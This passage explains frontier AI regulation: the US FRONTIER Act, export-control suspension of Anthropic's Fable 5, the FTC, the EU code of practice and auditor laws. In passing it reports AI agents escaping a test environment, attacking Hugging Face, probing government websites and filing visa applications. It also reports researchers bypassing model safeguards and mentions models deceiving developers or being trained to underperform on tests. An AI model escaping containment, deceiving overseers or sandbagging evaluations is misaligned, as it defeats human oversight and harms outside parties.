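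China's rules regulate the service rather than the model. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. They deal mainly with what a model tells its users, such as banned political content, so a model that could hack a power grid might comply if it answered political questions acceptably. The rules are binding and sometimes strict, but they provide limited evidence about how to regulate catastrophic risk.

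The maximum penalties differ widely. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns Korea's maximum fine in about half a minute, California's in 26 minutes, and the EU's in 11 days. Fines for several violations can add up, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine. Even so, a single $1 million penalty is too small to deter a large company that saves tens of millions by skipping a precaution.

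### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute in the United States places comparable duties on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has attracted the most attention of the bills proposed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same week OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had broken out of a test environment. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a release from Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called the bill the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far but doubted that Congress would pass it intact.

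The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The bill divides developers above that threshold into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
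|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on risks from internal use, register, hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

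The model report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger the public, but must explain each removal and give the government the full version. The developer breaks the law if it knowingly makes a false or misleading statement in the report, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith.

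Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened, so it cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must contact law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public, including employees, can also report incidents confidentially.

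Large developers must tell the Under Secretary about risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so a law that applied only at release would miss accidents in that period. The maximum penalty for breaching these duties is $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model, with penalties ten times as high.

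The sponsors set the tiers to spare smaller companies. Scott Franklin, another Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a company enters the higher tiers only if it passes both the revenue and the spending tests. A start-up with almost no sales could spend $5 billion on training and never have to publish a safety framework. Spending on AI is a better guide to danger than sales are, so the revenue test excludes some of the developers the bill most needs to cover.

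The compute threshold has a similar weakness, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation, so in a few years a model below 10^26 operations may be as dangerous as one above it today. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover such a model, whereas the European Commission can already extend its rules to a dangerous model below its own threshold.

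News reports sometimes confuse the FRONTIER Act with an earlier discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That 269-page draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. They later divided most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe the June provisions, several of which changed before July.

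| | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The large and very large tiers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Federal office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
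| Duration | Transparency and audit duties lapse after three years unless Congress renews them | No such expiry in the official summary |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the elections. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would require companies to report more kinds of incident. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Ten days after publishing her outline, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill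 as introduced lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress.

### Principles and specific rules

A legislature also has to decide how precisely to state a duty. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", with specific rules that prescribe a particular test or safeguard. Take the risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyber-attack. A legislature could write the duty as a principle:

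> A developer must reduce the risk that its model will contribute to a serious cyber-attack to an acceptable level before releasing it.

Or it could write a rule:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must run it on the regulator's 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off. If the model completes more than 20, the developer must not release it.

The rule specifies exactly what the developer must do, and a regulator can enforce it by checking a number. But a model that completes 18 of the 100 tasks passes, even if one of them is breaking into a hospital's network. The developer can also train its model to do badly on those tasks without making it less dangerous elsewhere. And the rule still prohibits releasing a model with strong hacking skills even if better safeguards make it safe to release. The principle avoids these mistakes, but the developer and the regulator may disagree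 about what is "acceptable", and a court may take years to decide between them.

Legislators can choose something between a broad principle and a precise rule. For example, they could require a developer to test a model for hacking ability with methods at least as demanding as those of outside experts, publish the results and explain why it thinks release is safe. Schuett and colleagues stress that principles and rules are two ends of a range, and that the best point on it can differ between requirements and change over time. A rule on incident reporting can be precise from the start because deadlines are easy to set, but tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to specify.

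For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly building the regulator's expertise. The law should then probably become more specific as people learn which safeguards work. They base this on the assumptions that experts understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them. They also assume that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has more reason to prefer specific rules.

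The economics of lawmaking also supports starting with principles. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule costs more to write, while a general standard costs more to apply to each case. A detailed rule is therefore most worthwhile when it will apply to many similar cases. A speed limit, for example, saves a great deal of argument because millions of drivers use the same roads. Detailed rules for foundation models would save much less, because a few companies release a few new models a year, each different from the last.

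But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is why their recommendation depends on close supervision. California adopted the flexible part of that recommendation without much of the supervision. SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, and the state can penalise developers for breaking their frameworks, but no official decides whether those frameworks are good enough. A vague framework may therefore be easier to comply with than a demanding one. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The EU's combination of a general duty, a detailed code and an AI Office that can judge the results is closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommend.

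China's 2024 technical standard for the security assessment of generative services is highly specific. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse. Officials can check such figures easily. The figures are much less informative about an AI agent that acts on computer systems for hours, because its danger lies in its actions rather than its answers to single questions.

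### Licensing before training or release

Under the laws in California and New York, a developer can release a model without the state's permission. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to convince a regulator that its model was safe enough before releasing it or, in the strictest version, before training it. Governments already license new medicines and nuclear power stations in this way. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and others, discussed licences as one way to make developers follow safety standards.

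Supporters favor licensing because it prevents harm that penalties cannot repair, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify restricting a model, and might have little information to support the decision. Under a licensing system, the developer, which has the information, would have to supply enough of it to get approval.

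Whether licensing is worth the delay depends heavily on how well the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Suppose that one new frontier model in 50 would cause $50 billion of harm if released, and that delaying each model for review costs the developer and the public $500 million. If the review catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models, it prevents an average of $600 million of harm per model (1/50 × 0.6 × $50 billion), and licensing is worthwhile. If it catches 40 per cent, it prevents $400 million and costs more than it saves. These figures leave out safe models that the regulator wrongly rejects.

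Opponents can accept that the danger is serious and still reject licensing because they doubt that current tests are good enough. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues question whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible. A medicine has a defined use, and its maker can test it on patients with the disease, whereas people can use a foundation model for almost anything and add tools to it after approval. The regulator would also need experts whom developers want to hire. Without them, it might approve almost everything, and the licence would give the public false confidence.

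Licensing before training is harder still, since there is no finished model to test. A regulator could examine the developer's security, its staff and its plan for stopping if the model became dangerous, but could only guess at the model's capabilities. Licensing only at release avoids this problem but comes too late to prevent accidents during testing or internal use. A regulator could combine the two approaches by checking security lightly before training and reviewing the model more fully before the developer gives it wide access to the company's own systems.

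Licensing might protect large companies from competition, since they can afford long reviews more easily than small companies can. A high compute threshold would limit this effect, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay for a review too. The threshold would not help a small company that wanted to build on a larger developer's model that the regulator had not yet approved.

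The registration clause in the FRONTIER Act bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a statement and pay a fee. This is a little like a licence, but the statement covers only the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, and the clause does not make registration depend on whether the model is safe. China's system is closer to licensing in practice, because companies generally wait for the authorities to accept their filing before launching a service to the public.

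The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards after an accident. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can get them back, so a review before release may be the only chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading. A legislature could require a licence to release the weights of the most capable models and rely on reporting duties and emergency powers for the rest. That would place the heaviest burden on open developers, who give outside researchers the most freedom to study their models, so refusing a release would require good evidence that the model was dangerous.

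## The case for using and enlarging agency powers

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models, but American agencies can already investigate AI developers. In June 2026, one agency forced a developer to take two models offline within hours. Supporters of agency action want governments to use such powers now and enlarge them where they fall short. Critics ask how far officials can stretch an old law and who controls those officials.

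### Where an agency's powers come from

An agency can compel a company to do something only if a statute allows it. The legislature may give the power to the agency itself, or to a minister who delegates it to the agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, gives powers to the Secretary of Commerce, who has delegated many of them to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A president can issue an executive order to direct how agencies use the powers they have, but cannot use one to create a new power over private companies.

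Governments change an agency's remit in four main ways:

- **Reading an old statute more widely.** This can take days, but a court may reject the new reading. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supplies, to make developers report their safety tests.
- **Issuing an executive order.** An order can give an agency new tasks quickly, but the next president can cancel it, as President Trump did with Biden's.
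- **Passing a new statute.** This is slow, but it gives the agency the firmest legal footing. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would be an example.
- **Creating a new body.** A new office can gather expertise, but it can compel companies only if a statute gives it powers or another agency lends it some.

### Existing agencies or a dedicated regulator

Existing agencies already have lawyers, investigators and legal powers, and they know their sectors. Whether a model is safe enough to read X-rays depends partly on what a hospital does when the model is wrong, and a medical device regulator probably understands this better than an AI specialist. Using existing agencies also means a bank that cheats its customers faces the same rules whether or not it uses AI.

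This argument is weaker for severe risks, which are often not specific to one sector. If a bank, a hospital and an airline all built on one model with a hidden flaw, their three regulators might each see one odd incident and treat it as a local problem. A regulator that supervised the developer could see all three incidents and order a single repair. It could also bring together the few people who know how to test frontier models, so that several agencies would not have to compete for them. And if it missed a clear warning, legislators would know whom to hold responsible.

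However, a dedicated regulator takes years to build. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Governments could combine the two approaches, with a dedicated regulator supervising the few companies that train frontier models and existing agencies supervising the many that use them. In early 2026, some Trump administration officials seemed to favour a strong central regulator, publicly describing their plans as an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. But the president's June order ruled out the kind of approval before sale that the FDA requires for medicines.

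### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised safety tests it had not run could break this rule. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994:

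1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The ban on unfair practices covers more conduct because it applies even when a company has made no false claim. The FTC has used it for about 20 years against companies with weak computer security, although Congress has never passed a general computer security law. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 2015, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. The FTC could similarly argue that a developer acted unfairly if it let AI agents escape from a carelessly guarded test.

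The FTC had examined AI companies several times before 2026. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information that concentrated on the company's advertising and public claims, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In 2024 the commissioners voted 3-0 to order companies to explain their AI investments and partnerships within 45 days. The current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic deals more directly with safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the inquiry as saying that it would probably cover harm to consumers from rogue AI systems and that the FTC planned to question top executives. The agency took its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation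 on 30 September, but the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The FTC may struggle to turn what it learns into safety rules. It has to show injury to consumers, whereas the agents mostly attacked companies and probed government websites. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of it. The order also has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable data security without explaining what the company had to do. An order to contain AI agents "adequately" might fail for the same reason, so the FTC would need to know which safeguards work.

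### Voluntary testing before release

The government's main experts on testing models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews in May 2026, according to an unattributed news report (Techyes, *Trump ai executive order*, 2026). CAISI evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but it cannot require access to a model or delay a release.

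Supporters can defend CAISI's lack of power by arguing that a developer may be more willing to show its weaknesses to a tester that cannot punish it. But the developer can also give CAISI too little time or ignore its findings.

President Trump added to this voluntary system on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according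 to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. This makes sense if the main danger is hacking, since the NSA knows which secret methods foreign governments use. It makes less sense for other severe risks, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being good at hacking.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This does not remove any licensing power an agency has under another law, a distinction that became important ten days later. Another section expressly preserves agencies' existing authority.

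### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners working on cyber-defence. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even an employee in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

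Lutnick used export control law. His order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

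- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither fits easily. The first concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Both require an export, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

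Commerce could reply that access to a model may transfer some of its technology, because a foreign company can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

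The evidence of danger was also disputed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities and, in one case, obtained code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment, and he named CAISI as the body responsible for such work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards warranted a worldwide suspension.

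Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

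When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary system, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Because such restrictions would apply to an individual company, the threat of them could deter free riding. But without published criteria, a developer cannot tell how much caution is enough.

### The Super Intelligence Force

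On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the vice president and the Treasury Secretary as members. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that at its first meeting, on 15 October, the group set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The group also formed a working group to see that companies carry out the White House Accord.

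The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. Clayton described the government as a "cop on the beat", but said that the FTC or the Justice Department would punish any wrongdoing. The Force itself can coordinate those agencies and pressure companies. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. To make reporting mandatory, the administration would need a new statute or an existing one that it could plausibly apply to AI developers.

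### The EU and Britain

The EU's AI Office has clearer powers because legislators wrote them for general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the AI Act (Article 91). If this information is not enough, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can hire independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

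A developer that refuses any of these requests risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the Act's safety duties. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Before demanding changes, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

Britain relies on its existing regulators to oversee AI. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply five principles within their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest decisions. The financial regulator therefore supervises a bank's use of AI, and the data protection regulator can act if a developer misuses personal information. No regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute's voluntary approach gets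 results. It helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it could not have stopped the release if it had found a serious flaw.

| Body | Main source of its powers | Can it demand information? | Can it test a model without consent? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | No general power | Yes, through an order or a court, if the developer broke the law |
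| CAISI | None over companies | No | No | No |
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act | Yes, about exports | No general power | Yes, if access counts as an export |
| Super Intelligence Force | None over companies | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office, with the Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over companies | No | No | No |

The United States has an awkward split between CAISI, whose experts can judge a model but have no power over it, and BIS, which claims that power but has to borrow the expertise. The FRONTIER Act's proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have brought more of the expertise and power into one office.

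### What American courts allow

American agencies have less freedom to interpret old statutes broadly than they had a few years ago. From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's reasoning may persuade them. If the FTC claims that poor containment of AI agents is an unfair practice, a court need not defer to that reading. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a "dangerous capability". Courts then check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

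The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Court also rejected a broad claim of power in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers act did not let the president impose tariffs, though only three justices relied on the doctrine. A licensing system for every frontier model, based on the general ban on unfair practices, would almost certainly raise a major question, though an FTC case about one developer's false claims probably would not.

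Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their authority altogether or violated the Constitution. This makes export law attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly, even where the law's wording fits the problem poorly.

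Presidents have also gained more control over regulators. For 90 years, Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, struck down that protection, so the president can now dismiss them at will. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections that probably no longer hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case on the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

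Congress therefore probably cannot protect the leaders of an AI regulator from dismissal if the agency makes and enforces rules. Weaker options suggested by the Congressional Research Service include requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from a member of the minority party. These requirements would make it harder for one party to use the agency alone, but they could also prevent it from acting. If a president left the minority seats empty, a commission that needed a minority vote could not act even against a dangerous model.

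### Political control and capture by industry

A president who can dismiss regulators can also press them to punish critics and spare friends. Lawfare calls the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" legally dubious, and Spencer Fane notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been a target of the administration. Neither shows that politics caused the June suspension, and Amazon's report offers an ordinary explanation. But Commerce acted by private letter and, as Kessler acknowledged, without a review by other departments, so outsiders have little evidence to rule politics out.

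Political control also has advantages. Voters can remove a president whose agencies ignore a danger or block useful products, but they have no direct way to remove an independent regulator that does the same. An elected leader may also be more willing than a cautious official to confront a powerful company.

The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without corruption, because a small agency depends on developers for information and technical help, and its staff may hope to work for them later. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to assign employees to work alongside government testers and to provide computing power for government research. This could make the tests much better, but testers who rely on a developer's help may hesitate to offend it. Competitors could try to influence an agency too. Amazon, whose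 report set off the suspension, sells its own AI models, though as a large investor in Anthropic it also had reason to want Fable 5 to succeed.

Independence from the president protects a regulator from political pressure but not from capture, since developers can lobby a commissioner as easily as a cabinet member. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal protect against both, because they make it harder to favour or punish a company without evidence. They also take time, which an agency may not have if attackers are already using a model. Congress could let an agency suspend a model immediately for 14 days but require it to justify any longer suspension in court. Under that rule, Commerce could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its evidence by 26 June.

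## The case for auditors and codes backed by law

An agency that has to defend its orders in court needs to know which safeguards a careful developer would use, and most people with this knowledge work for developers or private testing firms. Some reformers therefore think the choice between voluntary and binding rules is too coarse. They want the law to set a duty, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and private bodies to supply the details or check compliance. A legislature can do this by backing a code of practice, licensing auditors, or letting private regulators compete for clients.

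### Codes of practice

Independent experts drafted the code that spells out the EU AI Act's general duties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

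Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that states how much risk it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, adds safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. Independent outsiders must usually evaluate the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

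The chapter also makes some vague duties precise. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines that an official can easily check: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death.

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

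A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. It must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. If Meta used its own method to test for biological risks, for example, it would have to persuade the AI Office that the method was good enough, and it could expect more questions than a signatory.

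Bertuzzi reports that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The code does put pressure on developers, since the Act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. But Meta refused to sign, which shows that a large company could resist this pressure.

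The code gives developers less protection than a full safe harbour. Under the Act, a developer gains a legal presumption of compliance only by following harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards from Europe's standards bodies. A signatory that follows the code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could still find that it broke the law.

### Licensed auditors

Even when developers have a code to follow, somebody has to check that they follow it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The statute, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not become compulsory until a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The summary in LegiScan's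 *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditor's access to the company and on publishing the results.

California has a law that regulates auditors but expressly lets developers operate in the state without an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The applicant can accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

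Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors can sell audits of compliance with state AI law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must be objective, and they cannot punish employees who report misconduct. Legislators weakened one independence rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who wants to work for a developer could write a favorable report and apply for a job the day after the audit ends.

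The earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) offered developers in California a safe harbour as an incentive to pay for voluntary audits. If a state-approved body had certified a model before it injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The victim could still have won, but only by producing evidence to overturn the presumption. If lawsuits cost a developer $40 million a year on average and certification halved that, the developer would pay up to $20 million a year to be certified.

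The safe harbour would have benefited the public only if certified models were safer. If the certifier were lax, developers would have gained protection without taking more care, and victims would have lost compensation they deserved. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the enacted law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which gives developers a much weaker reason to buy one. Demand for audits may have to come from Illinois, customers, or the compulsory testing that California's governor recommended in November.

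The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outside checks nationwide. A yearly audit would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. A developer whose framework required very little could pass the audit by following it and still fail the verifier's assessment.

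| Measure | Must a developer hire someone? | What the outsider checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Compliance | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of AI systems, by methods the verifier proposes | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Compliance with state law | Registration compulsory for auditors from 1 January 2029 |
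| FRONTIER Act, audit | Yes, if it is a large developer | Whether it followed its own framework | Every year, starting within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Yes, if it is a very large developer | Whether its safety measures are adequate | At least every six months, once licensed verifiers are available |

The assessment would work as follows:

1. A would-be verifier applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It must describe its tests and staff, and show that it is independent of the AI industry.
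2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and employees.
3. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot keep bad findings from the government.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the fixes are good enough.
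5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

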